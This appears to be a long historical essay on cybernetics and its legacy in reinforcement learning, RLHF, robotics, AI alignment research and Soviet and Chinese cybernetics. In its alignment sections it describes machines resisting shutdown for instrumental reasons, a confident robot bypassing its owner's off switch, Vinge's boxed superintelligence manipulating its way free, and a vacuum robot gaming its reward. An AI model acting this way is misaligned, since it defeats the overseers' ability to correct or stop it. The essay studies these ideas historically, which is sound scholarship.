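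In 1979 Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton decided that researchers had neglected the simplest of Klopf's ideas, a learning system that wants something and changes its behaviour to maximise a special signal. A perceptron's trainer supplies the right answer, but this kind of system receives only a measure of how well it did and has to find out by trial what would have been better. Klopf had denied that the reward signal was special, since he thought ordinary excitation served as the reward. Barto and Sutton dropped that view but kept his idea that the system maximises something. Sutton and Barto (2018) dedicated the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement learning*, to Klopf's memory.

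Klopf wasn't their only source. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the name "reinforcement learning" to engineers of the 1960s, and Klopf credited Minsky's 1954 dissertation with an early network that learned from reward. The mathematics came largely from optimal control, a branch of engineering that looks for the best way to run a system over time. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct method for such problems. They distinguished tracking (keeping a system close to a chosen path) from optimisation (getting the best score).

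### Would such a machine settle?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has nothing to do when the room is at 20 degrees. A machine that maximises future reward acts whenever it can expect to gain. Suppose it receives 1 unit of reward at every step, and each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Its future is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If it can give up 3 units of reward once to raise the reward to 1.5 a step, its future becomes worth 15 − 3 = 12, so it will do this even though nothing was wrong beforehand. Ashby's imagined machine for running the economy would have stopped making changes once unemployment, crime and incomes met their targets. A heterostat in the same position would keep making changes as long as it could find a way to raise incomes. Klopf expected living things to reach their maximum rarely or never.

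Cybernetics gave people reason to expect that a machine would stay a regulated system, because it uses feedback and settles into a stable state. Reinforcement learning also uses feedback, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will settle.

A suitable choice of reward can restore the guarantee. If the reward is minus the square of the room's distance from 20 degrees, the highest possible score is zero, which the machine gets when the room is at 20 degrees. So a maximising machine doesn't necessarily pursue ever higher rewards. But even this machine differs from a thermostat, because it also takes future rewards into account. If it could lock the windows, it might do so while the room was still at 20 degrees, to stop people from letting in the cold later.

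### Human feedback as a control loop

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first train a model to predict text. People then compare its answers, usually in pairs, and the engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Nosrati and colleagues describe this process as a control loop, with the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller.

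This is broadly right, since people's reactions to what the model did change what it does next. The technique also has a documented ancestry, because its best-known early versions used an actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions while another predicts the reward. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published an early design of this type in 1983. *A. G. Barto's Publications* lists their 2020 look back at it, in an engineering journal that still has "Cybernetics" in its title.

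But the loop has no set point. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

where a and b are the two answers' scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give a chance of about 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The comparisons record which answer is better, but not how good an answer has to be before the training should stop.

Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score as the trained model drifts from the original. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per unit of drift. A style of answering that scores 5 with 1 unit of drift ends up with 4.8, while one that scores 6 with 9 units ends up with 4.2, so training favours the first style. In Klopf's terms, the engineers have combined a heterostat with something like a homeostat, which holds the model near a known state.

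The comparison also fails because a reward model usually stands in for people in the last stage of training. It can give a high score to an answer that a person would dislike, much as a torpedo that steers by engine noise will chase a decoy. The feedback loop also usually stops when training ends. If a released model annoys somebody, its weights stay the same unless the company collects the complaint and trains the model again.

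Human feedback is perhaps closer to Wiener's advice to have an expert teach a translating machine than to a steering engine, but this resemblance doesn't show that its developers got the idea from him. Nosrati and colleagues' history from Wiener to language models doesn't show this either, because it is mostly a sequence of dates.

### From Walter's tortoises to Brooks

In robotics, the link to cybernetics begins with Rodney Brooks's childhood in Australia. Brooks, who later directed MIT's AI laboratory, has recalled coming across Grey Walter's *The Living Brain* and building his own version of Walter's robot tortoise.

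As a student at Stanford in the late 1970s, Brooks saw a very different robot, the Stanford Cart. Nosrati and colleagues write that engineers first built it to study how to drive a moon vehicle from Earth. Hans Moravec gave it stereo vision so that it could find its own way around obstacles. It stopped to plan after every metre or so, and took about five hours to cross a cluttered room. Brooks later compared it unfavourably with Walter's tortoises, which had used a few cheap parts to move about for hours in a changing world.

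Brooks took from Walter mainly the evidence that a machine can get by without a detailed internal plan. When one of Walter's tortoises bumped into something, its circuit stopped responding to light and made it alternately push and turn until it was free. In 1986 Brooks proposed building robots from layers that work in a similar way, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer might avoid obstacles, another wander and a third head for distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one.

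In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued that the early robots had gone no further because electronic valves were too bulky and because the robots' builders had no way to describe part of a behaviour, so they couldn't design a complicated one piece by piece. His layers addressed the second problem, and he made them from small digital machines rather than the mathematics of feedback. He also argued that a robot should treat the world as its own best model. This conflicts with the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, though not necessarily with what they proved.

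Tucker (2026), in *Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence*, adds a case that doesn't fit the usual division between logic and robots. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*, also built a robot called Squee, and he treated logic as a way to make a machine act in the world. In a 1952 article, he used Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, to design Squee's sensing and steering.

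Tucker complains that people now present robots controlled by language models as if nobody had tried before to combine perception, action and adaptation in one machine. He is right about the history, since Ashby, Walter and Berkeley all worked on the problem. But his complaint also suggests that little of their work reached the people who build these robots.

### Did Wiener win under McCarthy's name?

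Cardon and colleagues quote Jordan's remark and say that deep learning renews the adaptive promise of cybernetics. They compare four kinds of machine, including the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists.

| Machine | Its world | What does the calculating | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetic | The surroundings | A black box | Negative feedback |
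| Early symbolic AI | A toy world | Logical reasoning | Solving a problem |
| Expert system | Specialists' knowledge | Selection among hypotheses | Examples and counter-examples |
| Deep learning | Large amounts of data as lists of numbers | A deep neural network | Reducing error against an objective |

Cybernetic machines and deep learning both work by reducing errors, which supports Jordan's view. But the homeostat was physically connected to what it regulated, whereas a deep network usually learns from stored examples that people have prepared. Thousands of online workers labelled pictures by hand for the image collection behind the 2012 contest, and the collection grew to 14 million pictures. Somebody has therefore decided what counts as an error before the network starts learning, as Ashby's outside controller did.

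Jordan is right about the techniques he lists, but his claim is weaker if Wiener's agenda includes Wiener's reasons for using them, such as explaining purpose in animals and machines or keeping people in control of what they build. An engineer can train a network without having a view on whether the brain is a regulator. Cardon and colleagues report that the old philosophical arguments carry less force for today's practical users, and one researcher they interviewed called designing networks "the job of a hacker".

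A cybernetic picture of the machine seems to have helped people keep these methods going while they were unpopular. Cardon and colleagues think a rival theory of the mind constantly drove supporters of neural networks through decades of mockery. Klopf had a theory that neurons seek pleasure, and Brooks remembered Grey Walter's robot tortoise. Once the methods worked well, other people could use them without that picture.

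Jordan's remark also gives McCarthy too little credit, because AI took more from him than its name. He went to Dartmouth wanting a computer to form conjectures in a language. Language models form conjectures in words, though they do so using neural networks, which he had not planned to use.

Jordan thought the reversal was "surely" temporary, because the pendulum swings more in AI than in most fields, but the reversal had not ended by 2026.

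## Whether AI alignment research got its warnings from Wiener

Historians can trace some of the techniques of cybernetics into today's AI from one paper to the next, but the warnings are harder to trace. Perhaps people worry about the purposes of machines today because Wiener did so in 1960 and others passed the worry on. Or alignment researchers may have got it from other writers, chiefly the statistician I. J. Good, and claimed Wiener as a predecessor after noticing how well he had put it. The works they cite fit the second explanation better, though a reference list is an imperfect record of what somebody has read.

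### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

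Good gave no timetable for the explosion. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, which never exceeds four. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them, each design takes two years and ten generations take twenty. Good's argument gives a reason to expect better machines, but it doesn't establish that they will arrive faster and faster.

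An engineer would call the explosion positive feedback, because each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker. In the same paper, Good guessed that a central region of the brain sends out more inhibition as the cortex becomes more active, and that this negative feedback stops one group of cells from setting off the whole cortex. He proposed no such regulator when he introduced the intelligence explosion. He wrote only that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, because people would need some control over the machine before they could trust its advice about controlling it.

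The danger Good described begins only when a machine can outthink everyone, but Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without great intelligence.

Good was also much keener than Wiener to see the machine built. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes". He admitted that its value could be negative, because it might make the human race redundant.

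B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless, since it is easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought Bowden's remark showed how easily intelligent people overlook the intelligence explosion.

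### What Good's references can show

Good's reference list includes only works he mentions in the text, and none are by Wiener. For the intelligence explosion he cites three earlier pieces of his own. The earliest is a 1951 review of a book by Hartree, the physicist who had objected to the phrase "electronic brain". So by Good's own account, he was writing about something like the explosion nine years before the Wiener article that alignment researchers quote. By 1951 he could have taken something from Wiener's books of 1948 and 1950, but not from that article.

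The list does include other cyberneticians, among them Ashby and Grey Walter, and a paper from the last Macy conference. Good cites Ashby for the claim that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they have enough connections and possible states. He concluded that builders could make up for a lack of ingenuity with money, since a carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10⁹. Cybernetics therefore helped lead Good to expect that a machine could become a mind, but he didn't cite it as a reason to fear losing control.

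Good was a member of the Ratio Club with Ashby, Walter and Turing. But Bates had invited people who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared, so Good's membership is better evidence that he reached those ideas independently than that he got them from Wiener. The club also kept no detailed record, so we can't tell from his membership what anyone there said about controlling machines.

Turing is a likelier source, since Good had worked under him during the war. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". This is much closer to Good's picture of humanity falling behind than to Wiener's factory.

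However, Good's reference list also leaves out Turing, whom he had worked with and whose ideas he must have known, so Wiener's absence doesn't prove that Good had learned nothing from him. Good certainly knew some of Wiener's work, because by 1959 he was referring to a "Wiener model" of the nerve cell. But the claim that Good's warning came from Wiener would need a letter, a diary or a recollection to support it.

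### From Good to Bostrom

Good's argument reached a wider audience through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's definition at length and said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought the machine Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

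The word "singularity" also links Vinge to the founders of cybernetics. He found it in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation with von Neumann, who had helped start the first American cybernetics meetings. Von Neumann had talked of technology approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. But Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not machines smarter than people.

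Vinge doubted that anyone could control a superhuman machine by confining it. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before using them. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for each minute the masters had. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

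Wiener had also worried about people and machines working at different speeds, but the factory in his example has no wish to escape. Vinge compares his machine to a human prisoner and gives no other reason why a fast machine would want to get out.

He also didn't think built-in rules would work. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer to build less restricted ones. This closely resembles Wiener's argument about the clever slave. Vinge even describes the dream of a safe machine as "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities. Yet he cites thirty sources, nine of them works of fiction, and none by Wiener or Ashby.

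One section of Vinge's article is about "Intelligence Amplification", a phrase close to the title of Ashby's 1956 paper. Ashby meant a machine that selects answers its designer couldn't find, while Vinge meant people thinking better by working closely with computers, so the phrase alone isn't evidence that Vinge had read Ashby.

Vinge's notes also show how easily people can lose track of who an idea came from. He credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s, but couldn't find where Good had written it and asked his readers for help. If he had also forgotten Good's name, the rule would have looked like his own. Wiener's warnings could have spread the same way, through people who remembered the argument but forgot where they had heard it.

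In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who helped found an institute to study the problem, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these speculations into a subject of research. Both acknowledged Good. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins from Good's thesis, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes his definition of the ultraintelligent machine. Both men also discussed at length how a machine can do enormous harm by pursuing an innocent goal, a danger Vinge had barely mentioned. In the best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into them.

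This is where their work comes closest to Wiener's. The LessWrong contributor who remarked on the overlap with Wiener's 1960 article was comparing it with two texts by Yudkowsky, who started the forum. One is about why wishes go wrong and the other is about how to design a friendly AI. The overlap surprised the contributor, and it probably wouldn't have if people on the forum had learned the argument as Wiener's. One reader's surprise is slim evidence about a whole community, but it suggests that Wiener was not part of its standard reading.

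Anyone who thought about computers and knew the stories Wiener used could also have reached his warning without reading him. He explained it through the monkey's paw, the genie in the bottle and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom keeps fetching water until the apprentice nearly drowns.

### The return of Wiener's sentence

By June 2016, Wiener and Bostrom were being cited together in an alignment paper. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want, and calls it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. It cites Bostrom's book a paragraph later. Wiener's article is the oldest work in its bibliography by fifteen years.

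They shortened the sentence, though, using an ellipsis in place of Wiener's point that a machine may act before people have the data to step in. The shortened version keeps his warning about choosing goals but omits the part of his argument that draws most on cybernetics.

The paper's method didn't come from Wiener either. It extends inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody's behaviour and works out what reward the person is pursuing. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers on the 2016 paper, had published on this in 1998. The paper also draws on economists' work on how employers can reward the wrong thing, including Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Russell may have known Wiener's warning for years, and it may have encouraged him. But the technical work behind the paper was well under way before the paper presented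 it as an answer to Wiener.

Five months later the same four people published *The Off-Switch Game*, which begins with Turing's radio talk, not with Wiener. It also draws on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine will usually protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. Another source is a 2015 paper in which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others looked for a way to make a machine accept being switched off. The researchers apparently chose whichever forerunner suited the problem, taking Wiener for goals and Turing for the off switch.

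Wiener's reputation as a forerunner then grew. In 2019 the collection *Possible Minds* used his *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its main point of reference. Russell named his essay in the collection "The Purpose Put into the Machine", after Wiener's sentence. That same year he also explained his approach to general readers in the book *Human Compatible*.

### A machine that is unsure of its purpose

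Wiener told people to make quite sure that they give a machine the right purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the best solution is to give it no specific purpose. Their robot's general task is to maximize a person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. In Ashby's terms, the regulator (the robot) starts work before the controller (the person) has finished communicating the target.

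They illustrate this with office supplies. A woman wants paper clips and staples, and a number θ between 0 and 1 describes her preference. If p is the number of paper clips and q the number of staples, her reward is

θp + (1 − θ)q

She goes first and can make two items, either both of one kind or one of each. The robot watches and can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she only wanted to do her own part as well as possible, she would make two staples. But a robot that expects her to do that will take two staples to mean that θ could be anywhere below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so it will conclude that she much prefers staples.

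| She makes | Her items are worth | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She does better by making one of each, which loses her 0.02 but gains her 4.1 from the robot. A robot with the fixed goal of making staples would have made 90 of them whatever she did. Because this robot is uncertain, she has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to learn.

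Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward. But the demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach a robot as well.

Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell the person its plan and wait to see whether she presses the switch.

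Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, and she always knows whether the action is good, she lets it happen in the good case and stops it in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, the robot's incentive to leave the switch working is

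Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the chance that she allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Here Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. The robot doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey, because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have done harm.

The argument depends on her decision being connected to the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than both of the robot's other choices. She also has to be competent, and more so when the robot is confident. The table adds a person who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

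| Chance that the action is good, according to the robot | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The unsure robot still waits for the person who makes mistakes, unless she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. The robot that is 99% sure bypasses her if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time. People would sometimes want a robot to bypass the person it is serving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will also bypass its owner.

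A designer therefore has to get the robot's uncertainty right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows that they are irrational, has less incentive to let them switch it off. One that is too unsure will keep deferring to them and be too inefficient to be useful.

The protection also lasts only as long as somebody can still respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the learning phase is over and the robot works unsupervised, its best policy is to act as if its average estimate were correct. In the staples example, it makes 90 staples and has no reason to hesitate, although it still doesn't know θ. The off-switch game avoids this problem only when the robot chooses to wait, which gives the person a chance to stop it. The 2016 papers therefore partly address the problem in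 the words they quoted from Wiener, but they don't solve the problem in the words they left out, that a machine may act too fast for anyone to check it.

### A reader of Wiener who was not alarmed

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, drew the opposite lesson from Wiener in "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", his essay in *Possible Minds*. He accepts almost all of the cybernetic account of the mind and credits Wiener with explaining purpose through feedback. He also credits him with foreshadowing the alignment problem, but calls the threat itself "chimerical". Pinker had certainly read Wiener, so his essay shows that someone can accept the cybernetic picture of the mind without sharing Wiener's fear.

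Pinker uses Wiener's own theory against him. Wiener thought a healthy society works by feedback, in that what its members notice and say affects how it is governed. Pinker infers that such a society can also correct its use of technology. He supports this with the history of free speech, which he thinks has depended on laws and norms and hardly at all on machines. The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to jail for his pacifism when the wireless was the latest technology. In Pinker's time, the most technically advanced Western countries scored highest for democracy and human rights.

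This is reasonable evidence that better technology doesn't inevitably bring repression. It is weaker evidence about AI, because feedback has to arrive in time. OpenAI took about a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a legislature would take far longer to respond.

Pinker also argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Human beings compete for dominance because natural selection made them that way, and he sees no reason why a machine that nobody bred for competition should want to take over. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. This is a good answer to Vinge's prisoner and Wiener's slave, but not to Omohundro's machine, which protects itself only as a means to some other goal. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it's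 dead.

Pinker argues that the story of the paper-clip machine refutes itself. It assumes that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also assumes that the AI is brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. The second objection conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. If being smart isn't the same as wanting something, a machine could understand what people meant and still have no reason to do it.

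His complaint about testing has more force, since engineers test their machines, and it is hard to believe that nobody would notice a problem until the galaxy was full of paper clips. But sensible people can set a bad goal, and a machine needn't be all-powerful for it to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Anyone watching would soon spot the fault, because the robot is slow and the mess is in plain view.

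## How machines were imagined where cybernetics kept its name: the Soviet Union and China

AI's American founders chose a new name partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics. Soviet scientists embraced the word "cybernetics", and by the early 1960s they used it for most of their work with computers. The word also lasted in China, largely because of the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen. If the name itself led people to picture machines as regulated systems rather than minds, they should have done so more in these two countries.

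### From pseudoscience to state science

Cybernetics at first met with hostility in the Soviet Union. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how, in 1950, the journalist Boris Agapov mocked *Time*'s cover picture of a computer in uniform and American excitement about "thinking machines". Soviet research libraries then took Wiener's *Cybernetics* out of general circulation. In 1954 a dictionary of philosophy called the subject a "reactionary pseudoscience" meant to turn workers into extensions of machines and to replace thinking people with machines. Soviet critics condemned cybernetics as both a false theory of the mind and a tool of control.

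Peters thinks the campaign was mainly anti-American, and that Stalin knew little or nothing about cybernetics. Military engineers went on building control systems on cybernetic principles, but they had to choose their words carefully, as the historian Slava Gerovitch explains in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. They said "storage" instead of "memory", and even "logical operations" was risky, because it might suggest that machines could think. So whatever they believed about feedback, engineers had a political reason not to describe a computer as a mind.

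The rehabilitation began in 1952, when a young military engineer, Anatoly Kitov, found a copy of *Cybernetics* in a secret library and decided it was serious science. He drafted an article and published it with his former teacher, Aleksei Lyapunov, and Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb. Party officials wanted public lectures first, so the article didn't come out until 1955, in a philosophy journal that had attacked cybernetics. In *Soviet Cybernetics*, Flores (2022) introduces a translation of the article and calls the original the first positive coverage of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press.

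Kitov read Wiener, and the influence is documented, but he and his colleagues changed the ideas they borrowed. They made the computer their main example instead of the servomechanism, and toned down the comparison between machines and minds. They recast models of human thinking as a "theory of self-organizing logical processes". They still compared nerve cells with switches, but asked readers to take this "from a functional point of view".

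In 1959 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Axel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer. Gerovitch recounts in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that scientists in fields that had suffered under Stalin used the new name for protection. Genetics, for example, became "biological cybernetics". The word soon covered so much that using it did not commit anyone to a particular view of machines.

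### Kolmogorov's case for living machines

The boldest Soviet argument for machine minds came from inside cybernetics. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the country's leading mathematicians, made it in a 1961 public lecture called "Automata and Life". Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968) included a version of the lecture in their collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*.

Friedrich Engels had defined life as the way protein bodies exist. Kolmogorov thought this was too narrow for an age of space travel, when people might meet thinking creatures with a different chemistry, perhaps shaped like mould spread over rocks. He preferred to define life and thought by what a system does. For example, a system thinks if people can discuss the problems of modern science intelligently with it. On that definition, he saw nothing in principle to stop people from making a living, thinking machine.

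Some people objected that a machine can't do what human thought can, because any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that it can't settle. Kolmogorov replied that they were comparing the machine with an imaginary person who can answer every question, and that by the same standard real people can't think either.

He did accept a limit, though a finite one. He called a number "medium" if a person or machine can go through that many items one at a time, and "large" if they can label any one item but could never go through them all. He put a medium number at about 1,000 for a person and 10¹⁰ for a machine. For a person, 10¹⁰⁰ is large, although 100 digits are enough to label any one of that many items. Even the most advanced machine can't solve a problem if the only way to do so is to sort through a large number of cases.

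Kolmogorov didn't think this ruled out a machine mind, because conscious thought seems to handle very little information. He thought a slalom skier processes much more information in 10 seconds than a mathematician does in 40 seconds of hard thinking. If so, a machine may be able to imitate the mathematician's thinking more easily than the skier's control of movement.

Kolmogorov also challenged the common view that cybernetics studies only systems whose aims someone has set in advance. Nobody set an aim for evolution, yet it produced creatures that set their own aims, and Kolmogorov wanted cybernetics to explain how. Ashby had deliberately left that question out of his theory of regulation, which took the goal as given.

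In practice, Kolmogorov was sceptical about the machines of his day. He described a program that stored about 70 songs, took four notes from one of them, found the other places where those four notes occurred, picked one at random and copied the note that came next. Then it searched again with the latest four notes. If it matched seven notes at a time, it would just copy out a song. He thought this imitated composing only outwardly, because nobody could yet say objectively how a being that wants music differs from one that doesn't.

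Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had defended cybernetics in print in 1955, replied that machines only carry out purposes that people have set, and quoted Kolmogorov's own encyclopaedia article in support. He also complained that people can prove anything by stretching a definition, even that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs. His warning about definitions is fair, but Kolmogorov's test is harder to pass, because discussing science intelligently is much closer to thinking than having four legs is to being a dog.

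In their foreword, Berg and colleagues agreed with Kolman about purposes but left open whether anyone could ever build a thinking being. So the two pictures coexisted under the name of cybernetics, and Kolmogorov had endorsed both.

### The economy as a feedback loop

The control picture had stronger political support. In October 1961 Berg's council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for a Party congress. The new Party programme included cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Economists described the whole Soviet economy as a system of connected control loops and hoped to make it "fully controllable" by managing its information.

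Peters credits Kitov with the first proposal anywhere for a national civilian computer network, in 1959. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Ukraine, became the main champion of OGAS (its Russian initials), a network for running the economy. The cyberneticians planned for regional computer centres to collect and process economic data for the planners, and for a network to join the centres into one system.

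Faster information can help a planner, as it helps a helmsman, because corrections based on old readings can cause larger and larger swings. But a network can't make factory managers report honestly, and somebody still has to decide how much steel the country needs.

Gerovitch writes that officials at every level resisted the reform because it threatened their power, and slowed it with endless reviews until it stopped. Equipment was also scarce. The institute founded in Moscow in 1963 to develop the system received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school, and its first network consisted of two machines.

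American officials took the plans more seriously than the Soviet government did. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's assistant Arthur Schlesinger warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries by feedback, using "self-teaching computers". He feared that the Soviet Union would control its machines too well, and wrote that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Kennedy then had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel on the subject. Wiesner, who had earlier backed Minsky and McCarthy's AI project at MIT, thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" ridiculous.

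### Soviet AI without thinking machines

Soviet researchers adopted the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1970s, and the leaders of the field mostly used it to mean a way of controlling things. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, gives the example of Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control who obtained an AI section on the cybernetics council in 1974. In 1986, while arguing for more AI research, he told the Academy that AI "in the literal sense of the word does not exist and will not exist".

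Although this is what one would expect if the name had pushed people towards control, Kirtchik attributes it mainly to two arguments made by Soviet writers. They argued that creative work isn't calculation, and that thinking is social, the product of generations of people living and working together. The second argument came largely from Marxism and Soviet psychology, not from the theory of feedback.

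In "Game", a 1961 story by the engineer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass zeros and ones to each other for hours by fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The organiser concludes that machines can't think. The American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument famous in 1980. The story shows that a system's parts needn't understand what they are doing, but the nerve cells in a brain don't understand what they are doing either. The story doesn't refute Kolmogorov's earlier claim that a system of many parts, each doing simple arithmetic, can have new qualities as a whole.

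Germogen Pospelov also wrote that a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between their programmers. Samuel had said much the same of his checkers program in 1960, while working for IBM in the United States, where the name "cybernetics" had been dropped. People evidently didn't need the word to see a machine as only a tool.

Dmitry Pospelov, a computer scientist who shared Germogen's surname, led the main research programme. He wanted to help people run systems such as seaports and cities. He thought these were too complicated for exact equations, partly because some of their components have free will. He criticised Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver for choosing among options that somebody had already listed. With the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, he proposed a machine that would build its own model of a situation and work out the options from it. His models used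 everyday terms such as "quite far" and "very close" instead of exact distances. So to control a port, the machine would need some of the common sense that people associate with minds.

He also drew on the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who thought many simple agents could coordinate better through local contacts than under central command. Glushkov wanted one system for the whole economy, so even those who pictured machines as controllers disagreed about what good control was.

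In "The Mystery of the Black Box", a satirical story by the Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, the supreme AI is called Control System. Ilyenkov feared that machines would regulate people and destroy their humanity through a logic of efficiency, whereas Wiener had worried about machines escaping regulation.

### Qian Xuesen's engineering cybernetics

Wang's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* begins the Chinese story with the academic year 1935–36, which Wiener spent at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 12 years before cybernetics had a name. Qian's *Engineering Cybernetics*, which he published in English in 1954, is a more certain starting point. According to P2P Foundation's *Chinese Cybernetics*, he built on Wiener's book and wrote his own in the United States, under partial house arrest. In 1955 the Americans let him go to China in exchange for 11 captured pilots.

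Guided missiles steer by feedback, but according to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022), Qian wanted a general engineering science of complicated systems with interacting parts. Existing control theory would be only one branch of it.

Ordinary servo theory needs a good description of the system being controlled. SysCoI's *Engineering cybernetics* (2021) places the turning point of Qian's book where he looks for a way to control systems whose properties are largely unknown. For example, if nobody knows which fuel mixture suits an ageing engine, a controller can look for it by hill-climbing. One of the last chapters takes up Ashby's ultrastability, so the book documents an idea from the homeostat passing into engineering.

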